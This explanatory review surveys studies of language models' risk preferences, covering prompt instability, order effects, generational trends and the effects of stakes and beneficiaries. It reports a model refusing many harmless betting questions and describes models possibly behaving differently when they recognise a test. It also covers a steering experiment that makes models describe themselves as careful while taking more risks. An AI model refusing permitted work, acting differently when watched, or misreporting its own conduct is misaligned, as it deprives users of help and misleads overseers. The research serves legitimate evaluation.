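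Each entry measures spread in tokens, so a higher number means a less stable model. The first row gives the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent, and the other rows give the gap between its highest and lowest values. For the two sets of variants, the researchers kept only the 80 per cent of results closest together. Opus 5 is by far the least stable of the four models, although the paper describes it in one sentence as the most stable.

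Chance cannot explain the gaps between the structural variants for Opus 5. Its standard deviation of 0.312 tokens is for single runs, and averaging over 50 runs reduces the error to 0.312/√50, or about 0.04 tokens. Thirty measurements with that error would typically span about 0.2 tokens, but the structural variants span 0.86 even without the most divergent results. Repeating one version of the question more times would only make the result for that version more precise.

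The largest gap, 1.459 tokens, could lower a certainty equivalent from 9.5, which is effectively risk-neutral on this ladder, to about 8. Under the CRRA formula, r would rise from about 0.07 to 0.24, enough to delay the switch to the riskier lottery by one row on the Holt and Laury list. The layout of the prompt can therefore determine whether Opus 5 looks risk-neutral or mildly risk-averse on this bet.

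Some of the instability may be reasonable. Two structural variants include a statement that the model's goal is to maximise its tokens, and some semantic variants include a statement that the tokens matter a great deal or convert to computing credits. A model with a real preference could respond to such information. The 0.95-token difference that comes from listing one option before the other is much harder to justify.

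The zeros for the other models also call for caution, because the ladder cannot distinguish a switching point of 9.1 from one of 9.9. A model whose switching point moved between them would score zero. The researchers also excluded the most divergent fifth of the results, so about seven structural and six semantic variants could have shifted a model's switching point without affecting the table. Even perfect stability on this bet would not show that a model treats other bets the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, becomes more cautious when the sums are large.

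### How much the order matters

Buchanan and Foster tested the effect of order directly by giving twelve models a choice between two identical investments, labelled A and B. The models should have chosen each letter equally often, but most strongly favoured one. Six of the seven open models favoured the first option.

They removed this pull toward the first position from their estimates by asking each question in both orders. Suppose a model's score for A beats its score for B by 1.5 when the risky fund is A, and by 0.5 when the safe fund is A. The model's real preference for the risky fund is half the difference between these gaps, or 0.5. The pull of the first position is their average, 1.0. When the safe fund is A, the model would pick it about 62 per cent of the time, although it prefers the risky one.

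All twelve models nearly always chose an investment with a higher return and no more risk over its inferior, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A among three investments. So they did have preferences, and the position effect changed their choices only when the options were almost equally good. It can still distort a measured certainty equivalent, which is by definition the point where the safe and risky options are equally good. Adding a third, clearly worse investment also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. These models could not reason before answering, and models that can may resist such effects better.

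*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the same problem in 30 models that chose between sooner and later rewards. The order of the options mattered most at certain time horizons, which were 20 to 50 years for the Claude models.

Whether a model refuses to answer can also depend on the order of the options. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. One question asked it to choose how many decisions an AI system could make without human review. It refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the sure option did. Testing only one order would have given a misleading refusal rate for this question.

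### One procedure, one answer

Three of the four models choose almost the same way however the prompt is worded. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that these models calculate each option's expected value and pick the option with the highest. The calculation gives 10 tokens whether the prompt is written like a contract or a story. If this is right, the models' choices are stable because of their method, and need not reflect a deep attitude to risk.

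Part of the evidence is that OpenAI's models became more stable and more risk-neutral over the same generations, though the two trends could have coincided for other reasons. More specific evidence is that the early models in that series were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt showed all the sure amounts together or asked them to explain their thinking before answering. Both conditions make it easier to work out the expected value and compare it with the sure amount.

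If using expected value were the only way to produce stable choices, risk-averse choices would be unstable. The researchers tested this prediction with realistic stories in which models often chose the safer option, and it held for only some of the stories. In three stories, the bad outcome was simply a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. Rewording these stories moved the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 of the distance between the worst and best payoffs, which would be 3 to almost 5 tokens on the 20-token bet. In three matched stories, the same bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Rewording those moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the distance, although the choices were just as far from risk-neutral.

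Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that a stated threshold gives the model one clear rule, never to risk crossing it, which the model applies whatever the sure amount or the wording. When the bad outcome is only a smaller number, the prompt leaves unclear whether to maximise the number or hold back for some unstated reason, so the model decides afresh each time. In some stories, most of the instability came from adding the sentence "your goal is to maximize X". A sensible human adviser might also change her answer on reading that sentence, because it supplies information the question lacked.

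Three stories of each kind is a small sample, but it shows that a model can be both stable and risk-averse. It does not show that the model's caution is a bias, because a closed bridge causes losses beyond the figure in the bet, and a risk-neutral planner who counted them might also refuse the gamble. One could test this by stating the size of those losses and then lowering it. A model that weighs the losses would accept the gamble once they were small enough, while a model that treats the threshold as absolute would still refuse when they were close to zero.

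Some experimental evidence also supports the idea that a single procedure produces stable choices. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), researchers at Microsoft first asked models how likely various outcomes were, then trained them to keep to those probabilities and choose the action with the highest expected utility. The models' choices became considerably more coherent, in many cases also on subjects and phrasings that were not in the training. This makes the explanation more plausible, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6 became stable in the same way.

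### What a model says about risk and what it does

Earlier evidence gave reasons to doubt whether models can accurately report their attitude to risk, although a questionnaire would be much easier to run than thousands of bets. Kocielnik and colleagues went further by using activation steering, which let them add the same pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it filled in a questionnaire and while it played a game. If one attitude to risk governed both, steering should change both the questionnaire answers and the choices in the game.

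The researchers used four small open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The games were the balloon task and a card game in which each further card may bring a gain or a loss, and the questionnaires were DOSPERT and a general personality inventory. The researchers built their patterns in nine ways, from four kinds of material, and counted an effect only if it was far larger than the effects of random patterns.

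| Material behind the pattern | Methods | Effect on behaviour in the games | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 2 | 11 of 16 cases | 24 of 32 cases |
| The model's own choices in the game | 2 | 16 of 16 cases | weak and inconsistent |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person, or broad personality profiles | 5 | 0 of 40 cases | 31 of 40 cases |

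Only the instructions changed both, and much of their effect on behaviour was superficial. An instruction such as "Flip as many cards as possible" is about risk but also about large numbers. When the researchers removed the parts of the pattern that reflected wording, quantities and similar cues, 32 per cent of the effect on behaviour remained. Even at higher doses, this remainder was no longer clearly distinguishable from the effect of a random pattern.

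Patterns built from a model's own choices mainly affected the game they came from. A pattern from the card game kept only about 7 per cent of its strength in the balloon task, and the same was true in the other direction. These small models may not have a general attitude to risk that a questionnaire could describe.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a pattern that changes a model's behaviour with one that changes how it describes itself. When both pointed the same way, behaviour and self-description moved together in 91 per cent of cases. When they reversed the self-description pattern, the two moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Researchers can therefore make a model describe itself as more careful while it takes more risks. The experiment deliberately interfered with small models, so it doesn't show how often such a mismatch arises without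 interference in a leading model.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, an earlier study by much the same group, offers some evidence on larger models without steering. Eleven models answered questions about how they intended to play the card game and then played it. Intention and play had a correlation of 0.22 when both took place in one conversation and 0.12 when they took place in separate ones, where the model could not see its earlier answers. The difference could be due to chance. Intentions therefore accounted for at most about 5 per cent of the variation in play within one conversation, and about 1 per cent across separate ones. In people, the correlation between stated intentions and behaviour averages about 0.47 across many kinds of behaviour. General personality scores did not predict the models' risk-taking.

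A model's choices between options can also fail to predict its behaviour in other tasks, even when those choices are very regular. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes concerning religion, animals, countries and policy. A single ranking per model and subject predicted 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back, but the preferred outcomes did not work as incentives for the models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff in dedicated preference tests than in strategic games. Neither result concerns risk, but both suggest that a model's stable choices between bets may be a poor guide to what it does in a different kind of task.

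### Lotteries the model has read about

Holt and Laury's list has appeared in economics papers and lecture notes since 2002, and Kahneman and Tversky's problems for longer. A model trained on these texts may reproduce the choices people made, which would make it look cautious in the way people are, or the choices the textbook says they should have made, which would make it look risk-neutral. The direction of the bias in a test is therefore hard to predict.

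The problem, usually called contamination, is most serious when researchers reuse published questions. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) does so deliberately, so that models' answers can be compared with people's. Changing the numbers in a question only partly solves this. A computer program generated the games in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), but the paper notes that their basic structures are abundant in training text. The same is surely true of the 20-token bet, because although few models can have been trained on that exact prompt, all of them have been trained on choices between an even chance and a sure amount.

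Some researchers think that memory explains little. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) argues that models cannot just be repeating known experiments, because the effect of framing a choice as a gain or a loss varies between scenarios. According to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), the economist John Horton similarly thought in 2023 that models had probably read many experiments but could still generalise to new scenarios. These arguments count against word-for-word recall, but they don't rule out a broader kind of imitation, in which a model has learned how people usually talk about investments or medical risks and answers in that style. Such imitation would also vary between scenarios.

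Researchers can at least test for word-for-word recall if they use a control. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic descriptions, asked two models to pick the original text from among altered versions, where guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Luna picked the original in 26.1 per cent of cases and a model called Jev-1.14 in 28.6 per cent. On unpublished descriptions, the figures were 26.0 and 30.6 per cent, so the models were responding to something in the style of unaltered text rather than recalling it. A similar test on famous lotteries would need a matching set of unpublished ones, or researchers could mistake a response to style for memorisation.

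### Recognising a test

A prompt that begins "YOU are playing a choice game" is unlike a typical customer request, so a model may recognise it as a test. The model might then choose more cautiously because it expects a safety assessment, or it might treat the bet as an arithmetic exercise and maximise expected value. In either case, its choices in the test are a poor guide to its advice in ordinary use.

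Mikaelson and colleagues list this among the reasons to distrust hypothetical questions, and two of their semantic variants are relevant to it. In one, they told the model that the question was part of an AI safety evaluation, and in the other, that it belonged to a study of AI risk preferences. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 had spreads of 0.001 tokens or less across the semantic variants. This is mildly reassuring, though the researchers set aside some results, which could include those from either of these two variants.

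More importantly, the experiment compares a prompt labelled as a test with one that already looks like a test. If a model recognises both as tests, its choices will match even if that recognition changes them a great deal. A better experiment would hide the bet in ordinary work, such as a long email thread in which a sales manager asks which of two contracts to sign, and compare the model's choice with the one it makes when given the numbers alone. The story would have to leave the client's goals and finances unchanged, because otherwise the new facts could cause a difference.

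### Stakes that nobody pays

Researchers can't pay a language model the way Holt and Laury paid their participants, and promising payment may do little. *Artificial Effort* (2026) promised models 50 cents for each correct answer to a series of puzzles and found no significant effect on their performance. But puzzles measure effort, and a promise that doesn't make a model try harder might still change how it bets. Several models did become more cautious when Mikaelson and colleagues merely described a consequence for the tokens, such as extra computing power.

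The lack of real stakes may matter less in tests of a model that gives advice than in experiments on people. A person can lose her savings in real life but risks nothing by answering a hypothetical question. A model that advises a company has no money at stake in either case, and a realistic test can give it the same text as a real request. The difference between a test and real use is wider for a model that acts on its own, because a purchase or a trade changes the situation it faces next, and a single choice between two bets leaves this out.

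## How cautious models are, and how this has changed across generations

The first studies to give models such tests found conflicting evidence on whether models were cautious. In Ouyang and colleagues' 2024 survey, some models invested almost nothing and one invested everything. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five leading models with people. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro came out more risk-averse than people, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini came out risk-seeking. Some of that disagreement was real, but some came from how the researchers scored the task.

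### Ten boxes and a coin

Li and colleagues used the Cambridge Gambling Task, a standard test in psychology. The player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, one of which hides a coin. She guesses the colour of that box and stakes 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95 per cent of her points. She wins that amount if she is right and loses it if she is wrong. She can tell the odds from the boxes, so six red boxes mean a 60 per cent chance of red. The game lasted 64 rounds, with the score reset to 100 points every eight. The researchers also recruited 120 people in China to play it.

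They then fitted four numbers to the choices: a bias toward red (c), a distortion of the odds (α), risk aversion (ρ) and consistency (γ), which is how reliably the player picks the stake with the highest value under the formula. The formula values winning at log(1 + new score) and losing at log(1 + ρ × new score). When ρ is close to zero, the value of losing barely depends on how many points remain, so the player has little reason to stake less than the maximum.

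| Player | Usual stake | Median ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | under 30%, more at the best odds | 693 |
| GPT-4o | under 50% | 513 |
| People | about 25% at poor odds, much more at good odds | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | over 60% | 0.36 |
| o4-mini | about 90% | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek R1 | about 90% | 0.002 |

A risk-neutral player would also stake the maximum, so high stakes alone don't show that the last three models were risk-seeking. With six red boxes and 100 points, staking 95 on red leaves the player with either 195 points or 5, an average of 119, while staking 25 leaves an average of only 105. A risk-neutral player would therefore get a ρ near zero. DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini staked about as much as one would expect from a risk-neutral player, and they had the highest scores. Claude gave up some expected points by staking less, so by the usual definition it was mildly risk-averse,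 though it still outscored people.

Large values of ρ are also hard to interpret, because at a score of 100, a ρ of 6 and a ρ of 700 predict almost the same stakes. The large gap between people and GPT-4o in the table therefore means little, and GPT-4o's total scores did not differ significantly from people's. There is better evidence that Gemini differs from people, since it staked little and scored less than they did.

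The formula also uses α both to predict which colour the player picks and to represent how likely she thinks that colour is. All five models nearly always picked the more likely colour, correctly, so their α values were close to the upper limit of 5. At that limit, α implies that the player believes six red boxes in ten give red an 88 per cent chance. A player that confident would have to be very cautious to stake less than half her points, but a player who knew the chance was 60 per cent would not.

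Models and people differed most clearly in how they responded to the odds. Under Bernoulli's logarithmic curve, the best stake is a share 2p − 1 of the score, where p is the chance of winning. That is 20 per cent of the score when the chance is 60 per cent, and 80 per cent when it is 90 per cent. People raised their stakes in roughly this way as the odds improved, while most of the models staked about the same share at any odds.

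DeepSeek R1 was one of the two boldest players in the box game, but it was the most loss-averse model in another task from the same study, a card game whose payoffs the players had to discover for themselves. Its fitted weight on losses was 1.87 times its weight on gains, while the median ratio for people was 0.59.

Of the five models, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 staked the most, and only those two were built to reason at length before answering.

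### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, studied this difference with 20 models and 360 people in the United States. Six of the models were versions of the open model Olmo 3 saved partway through training. Everyone chose between the same three pairs of bets:

- a 33 per cent chance of 100, or a 34 per cent chance of 96
- an 80 per cent chance of 5,000, or a sure 3,500
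- a 10 per cent chance of 7, or a 20 per cent chance of 4

Each pair also appeared with losses in place of gains. In some questions the researchers stated the odds. In others they showed only 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, because people often choose differently when they have to learn the odds from experience. The researchers asked the models to answer with a letter alone, a letter and one sentence of explanation, or a letter and a brief mathematical explanation. Counting both orders of the options, each model got 324 questions, and the researchers asked each question ten times.

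The table shows how closely each model's choices correlate with those of an imaginary chooser who always picks the option with the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 means that the model's choices matched this chooser's exactly.

| | Leading reasoning models | Leading conversational models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 | – |
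| Correlation with expected value | 0.86 to 1 | below 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Effect of the order of options | almost none | large | small |
| Effect of a history in place of stated odds | slightly further from expected value | much further | closer |

Conversational models were more like people in only some respects. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with people, at 0.42, and people's choices were more consistent than the conversational models' when the order changed or gains became losses. The low figure for people is partly due to the design, since the researchers chose bets on which people tend to depart from expected value.

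Business decisions rarely come with stated odds, so it matters how models choose when they see past payoffs instead. Some of the effect of these histories may be reasonable, because 20 past payoffs can easily make the worse option look better. Many models came closer to expected value with 100 payoffs than with 20. But the smaller open reasoning models moved much further from expected value than GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek R1 did, so a model that handles stated odds perfectly may still do badly with past payoffs.

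Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to choosing by expected value. Surprisingly, asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them away again. More than half of the reasoning models were unaffected by either request. Ge and colleagues did not test whether the explanation came before or after the choice, and an explanation written afterward can hardly have improved the choice.

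To find the source of the difference between conversational and reasoning models, researchers compared open models of the same family and size. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its counterpart for mathematics, behaved like a reasoning model. Larger Qwen models and the Olmo models showed the same split. In Olmo, the difference was present after the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and later stages changed little.

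These results show that reasoning models follow expected value closely, but not that they are exactly risk-neutral. Under the CRRA formula, a chooser with any r between about −0.24 and 0.27 makes the same choices on all three pairs as a risk-neutral one. A model with an r of about 0.29, GPT-4.1's value on the 20-token ladder, would choose differently only on the first pair, where the expected values are 33 and 32.64.

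The fitted risk parameters do not show whether GPT-5.1 is cautious. The parameter σ is 1 for a neutral chooser and lower for a cautious one, while γ measures how much the chooser distorts the odds. The best fit for GPT-5.1 has a σ of 0.87, which is mildly cautious, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which is risk-seeking and excludes the estimate. With suitable values of γ, both a σ of 0.87 and one within the interval predict the higher-value option in all three pairs of bets, so three pairs are too few to distinguish a cautious chooser from a risk-seeking one.

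### From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6

The ladder of sure amounts measures the level of caution better, and Mikaelson and colleagues used it on 15 OpenAI models from five generations. The average certainty equivalent for an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1 would give up almost a quarter of the bet's expected value to avoid the risk, while GPT-5.6 is as close to risk-neutral as this ladder can measure.

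The smaller versions changed less steadily. The smallest model, nano, became more cautious for a while, falling from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4. The mini version rose from 7.23 in GPT-4 to 10.02 in GPT-4.1, which is slightly risk-seeking. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutral.

The researchers ran this series without hidden reasoning, so time to think before answering does not explain why the newer models became risk-neutral. In this respect the trend goes further than the difference Ge and colleagues found. A recent model can apparently be risk-neutral on a simple bet without working through it at length.

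A separate study, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), had similar results with sums between 20 pence and 12 pounds. It gave nine models a choice between a sure amount and an even-odds gamble, sometimes with losses. The table shows how often some of them gambled.

| Model | Gambled when the gamble was worth more | Gambled when it was worth less |
|---|---|---|
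| GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 | 94.3–99.9% | 0.2–10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% |

A model that made only random errors would turn down good gambles about as often as it accepted bad ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down 16.5 per cent of good gambles and accepted 10.8 per cent of bad ones, so it leaned slightly toward safety. Llama 4 Maverick turned down more than two thirds of good gambles, but it hardly distinguished good from bad, and none of the formulas that Marks and Vollberg tried fit its choices well.

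When the two options were worth the same on average, most models took the sure amount. This doesn't lower their average payoff, but a study that included many such ties and counted every safe choice would make a risk-neutral model look cautious. The models also showed little of the loss aversion typical of people. Their fitted weight on losses was 0.88 to 1.59 times their weight on gains, compared with about 2 times for people.

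In July 2026, by contrast, Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were risk-averse when choosing between investments. Models from different companies varied enough in their caution that they would build quite different portfolios from the same menu. The models had no time to reason, so they may have defaulted to cautious choices that they would have rejected after a calculation. The investment setting may also have contributed, because even some models that are risk-neutral on bare bets become more cautious when choosing between investment funds. Giving the same models the same menus with time to reason would show how much of their caution comes from answering without it.

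### Seven families, old and new

The OpenAI series covers one company and one bet. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families:

- Claude Sonnet 4 and 5
- GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol
- Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.8 Flash
- DeepSeek V3 and V4 Pro
- Llama 3.3 and 4
- Kimi K2 and K3
- GLM 4.6 and 5.2

The study first measured each model's baseline with 16 kinds of even-odds dollar bet, presented as numbers only, which combined four expected values with four degrees of spread. It then ran 21 more tests, of which eight used tokens with different beneficiaries and consequences, and 13 told a realistic story, such as a choice between two crops during a drought. Comparing each result with the baseline shows how much the context changed the model's choice beyond the effect of the numbers.

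The older models were more cautious, and context changed their choices more often. On the scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, their averages ranged from 0.17 for GPT-4o to 0.46 for DeepSeek V3. A model with a score of 0.17 would accept about 3.4 guaranteed tokens instead of a 50% chance of winning 20. Context changed the older models' choices in 65 of 131 usable tests, compared with 43 of 141 for the newer models. Gemini had the steepest drop, from 13 tests to one.

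Arithmetic errors rarely explain why models, including the older ones, chose the option with the lower expected value. The researchers collected 13,538 answers in which a model had made this choice, and had two other language models classify the written reasoning. Miscalculation explained at most 5 per cent of any model's lower-value choices, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11 per cent. Most models stated an expected value in at least 93 per cent of these answers, and it was usually correct. GPT-4o stated one in only 52 per cent.

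Many older models calculated which option was worth more on average, then chose differently because of the story. Newer models do this less. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that ignored the story altogether rose in all seven model families, from 35 to 93 per cent in OpenAI's. The models' written reasoning fits their choices well here, though it may not show what produced them.

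This change has both a benefit and a drawback. A model whose choices don't depend on the story will not turn down a good bet because the situation sounds frightening, but it may also fail to account for a debt the client has to repay tomorrow.

### Risk profiles and the exceptions

Mikaelson and colleagues give each model a risk profile with three parts. One part, the level, is the model's average position relative to neutral across the 21 tests. Every newer model was on the cautious side of neutral except Qwen3-8B, a small open model with only six usable results. Most were close to neutral, and Claude Opus 5 was clearly the most cautious of the leading models.

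The second part, sensitivity to subject, measures whether a model is cautious about some subjects and risk-seeking about others. No model showed this pattern. The result is more informative for Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which were clearly cautious in most tests, than for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, whose choices were rarely far enough from neutral to count as either cautious or risk-seeking. Subjects could still have affected the models' choices, because a story can make a model much more cautious without ever making it risk-seeking.

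Finally, models differ in how sharply they switch from the bet to the sure amount. Most go from always taking the bet to always taking the sure amount within one step of the ladder, but Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often change gradually, as people do. Suppose two models have a certainty equivalent of 8, and a client has to choose between a sure 7 and the bet. A model that switches sharply will recommend the bet every time, while one that switches gradually will sometimes recommend the 7, so the client may get different advice if they ask again.

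The results on bare numbers rank the models differently. The table converts these results into the sure amount each model treated as equal to an even-odds bet. A risk-neutral model scores $3.80 on the small bet and $190 on the large one, for the same reason it scores 9.49 on the token ladder.

| Model | Even chance of $8 or nothing | Even chance of $400 or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $2.75 | $65 |
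| Llama 4 Maverick | $3.40 | $123 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.22 | $137 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $3.62 | $165 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3.77 | $172 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $3.70 | $185 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $3.80 | $190 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $3.80 | $190 |

GLM 5.2 would accept 65 dollars instead of a bet worth 200 dollars on average. That implies a risk-aversion coefficient r of about 0.62, more than twice that of GPT-4.1 on the token bet. The newer GLM and Llama models were more cautious on bare numbers than their predecessors, against the general trend. GLM was the only family in which the newer model chose the option with the lower expected value more often.

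Llama 4's caution may be a response to missing information. In its written reasoning, it treats the decision-maker's attitude to risk as unspecified and assumes a default, which is sometimes cautious. When a prompt explains who is deciding and why, the model comes within 0.05 of neutral in 20 of the 21 tests. A company that typed in only the figures would therefore encounter caution that it might never see if it described its situation fully. GLM 5.2 also comes close to neutral in the token tests and in the stories about AI systems.

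Opus 5 shows the opposite pattern: it is only mildly cautious when the options are bare numbers, but nine of the 13 stories made it more cautious and none made it less so. The largest shifts came in stories about an AI system's own position, such as how many decisions it may make without human review. A company deciding whether to enter a market wouldn't ask about that, so the average for Opus 5 may exaggerate its caution as a business adviser. Sonnet 5, also from Anthropic, stayed close to its baseline in every test. As with GPT-4o and o4-mini, which company made a model is a poor guide to how cautious it is.

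### A model that would not answer

Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their comparisons. In the basic token game, it refused every time when choosing for itself and 69 per cent of the time when choosing for a person. It refused 70 per cent of the questions in stories about AI systems and 33 per cent in stories about people. Refusal rates reached 33 per cent on some bets presented without a story. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 answered all of their questions (17,750 and 18,150 respectively).

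The paper's detailed results suggest that these refusals were not caused by risk aversion, although its introduction describes them as "more extreme risk aversion". Every question offered a sure amount, so a model that disliked the bet could avoid it without refusing to answer. If dislike of risk were behind the refusals, we would also expect more of them when the bet was more spread out, but neither the spread nor the expected value explained the pattern. Reversing the two options, however, could change the refusal rate enormously. The refusals came with a code from a safety filter that gave no reason, so something in the wording may have triggered them.

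Counting such refusals as safe choices can make a risk-neutral model look strongly risk-averse. Suppose a risk-neutral model refuses 60 per cent of questions, regardless of the sure amount offered. If researchers count each refusal as a choice of the sure amount, the model's share of safe choices never falls below 60 per cent, and it appears to prefer even 5 tokens to a 50 per cent chance of 20. If they exclude the refusals, its certainty equivalent is 9.5 tokens, close to the gamble's expected value of 10.

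Dropping refusals from the data can also mislead. If a model refuses mostly when the options are in one order, nearly all the remaining answers come from the other order, and a habit of picking the first option then looks like a preference about risk. Opus 5.5's attitude to risk is therefore unknown, and measuring it would require prompts that do not trigger the filter.

None of these studies tested the GPT-6 series, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The trend within OpenAI's models suggests that GPT-6 would be close to neutral on simple bets. Claude Fable 5 is harder to predict, because the most recent Anthropic models tested include one that was nearly neutral, one that was often cautious and one that frequently did not answer.

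## How stakes, beneficiaries and setting change a model's choices

Claude Sonnet 5 looks close to risk-neutral on average. Mikaelson and colleagues gave it 21 stories and token games, and none moved its choices away from its number-only baseline. But when they raised the size of a plain dollar bet, Sonnet 5 was the most cautious of the six models they tested. An average over many tests hides differences like this, which matter to a company whose decisions involve much larger sums than a typical test.

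### From 10 dollars to 10 million

In the test of stakes, every bet was equally likely to pay 50 or 150 per cent of its expected value. The smallest bet paid $5 or $15, and the largest paid $5 million or $15 million. The table gives each model's approximate risk premium as a share of the bet's expected value. The premium cannot exceed 50 per cent, because the worse outcome still pays half the expected value.

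| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Sure amount it finds as good as the largest bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | $7.6 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | $8.5 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | $8.5 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | $9.2 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero | about $10 million |

No single value of r fits the first four models. Under the CRRA formula, multiplying both payoffs by a million doesn't change the percentage premium, but Sonnet 5's r would have to rise from about 0.7 to 1.9 to fit its choices.

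Some increase in caution makes sense for a person, since 5 million dollars is a much larger part of her wealth than 5 dollars. At both ends of the range, GPT-5.6 Sol chooses like someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and a fortune of about 6 million dollars. The other three models are more cautious than logarithmic utility can explain. For the largest bet, it implies a premium of at most about 13 per cent, even for someone who owns nothing else, and about 0.1 per cent for a firm with a billion dollars. The prompt didn't mention the chooser's wealth, so the models may have answered as if for an ordinary person, but a large firm that followed the same answers would give up money for very little benefit.

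Mikaelson and colleagues warn about testing a model on small sums and then trusting it with large ones. They imagine a risk-neutral hedge fund manager who lets a model handle a little money before giving it the whole portfolio. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass the small trial perfectly. With the full portfolio, it would turn down a bet worth $10 million on average for a sure $9.3 million, and each such choice would cost the fund $700,000 on average. It would still take the bet over a sure $9 million, so the loss occurs only when the safe option is nearly as good as the bet. The range of safe amounts that lead to such a loss is three times as wide for Sonnet 5.

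The steady results for Llama 4 and Qwen3-8B may be due to the prompt in the stakes test, which gave the models the expected value and could have steered these two towards it. On the number-only baseline, Llama 4's choices imply a premium of roughly 15 per cent for a 200-dollar bet of the same shape, and Qwen3-8B took the sure amount at every step when the bets were widely spread. Sonnet 5, by contrast, was more cautious about small bets in the stakes test than on the baseline. The rise in caution with larger sums is therefore better evidence than the exact level of caution at either end, because the prompt stayed the same as the sums changed.

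### Choosing for itself, for a person or for another AI

To test the effect of the beneficiary, the researchers reused the even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They told the model to choose for itself, for a human user or for another language model. When choosing for a user or another model, it had to estimate what that beneficiary would prefer. The table shows the certainty equivalents, on a ladder where a risk-neutral model normally scores about 9.5.

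| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

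The choices of Kimi K3 and Opus 5 changed most with the beneficiary. Both models would give up about a fifth of the bet's expected value to spare a person the risk, but they were fairly close to risk-neutral with their own tokens. Opus 5 was more risk-averse with its own tokens than with another AI system's, and Kimi K3 showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers for all three beneficiaries.

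Llama 4's shift is probably smaller than it looks. A sure 10 tokens and the bet have the same expected value, so its score could move from 10.44 to 9.58 just by breaking that tie differently, which wouldn't change the user's expected return. Tie-breaking can't explain the scores of Kimi K3 and Opus 5, because both would usually take a sure 8 tokens over a bet worth 10 on average.

Whether their caution is a mistake depends on what the user wanted. The scores are reasonable predictions of what people choose, since they correspond to an r of about 0.25 and about two thirds of Holt and Laury's participants had an r above 0.15. GPT-5.6 Sol predicts people badly by that standard, but its answer would serve a company whose shareholders own many other stocks better than advice suited to a typical nervous person. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of agents share a decision,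 which adds the question of who is responsible for the result.

### When the tokens buy something

In a second round, the researchers kept the bet in tokens but explained what the final number of tokens would determine. When the model was choosing for a person, each token was worth 10 dollars. When it was choosing for itself or another AI, more tokens meant either more computing power or stronger steering of that system's future answers towards helpful behaviour.

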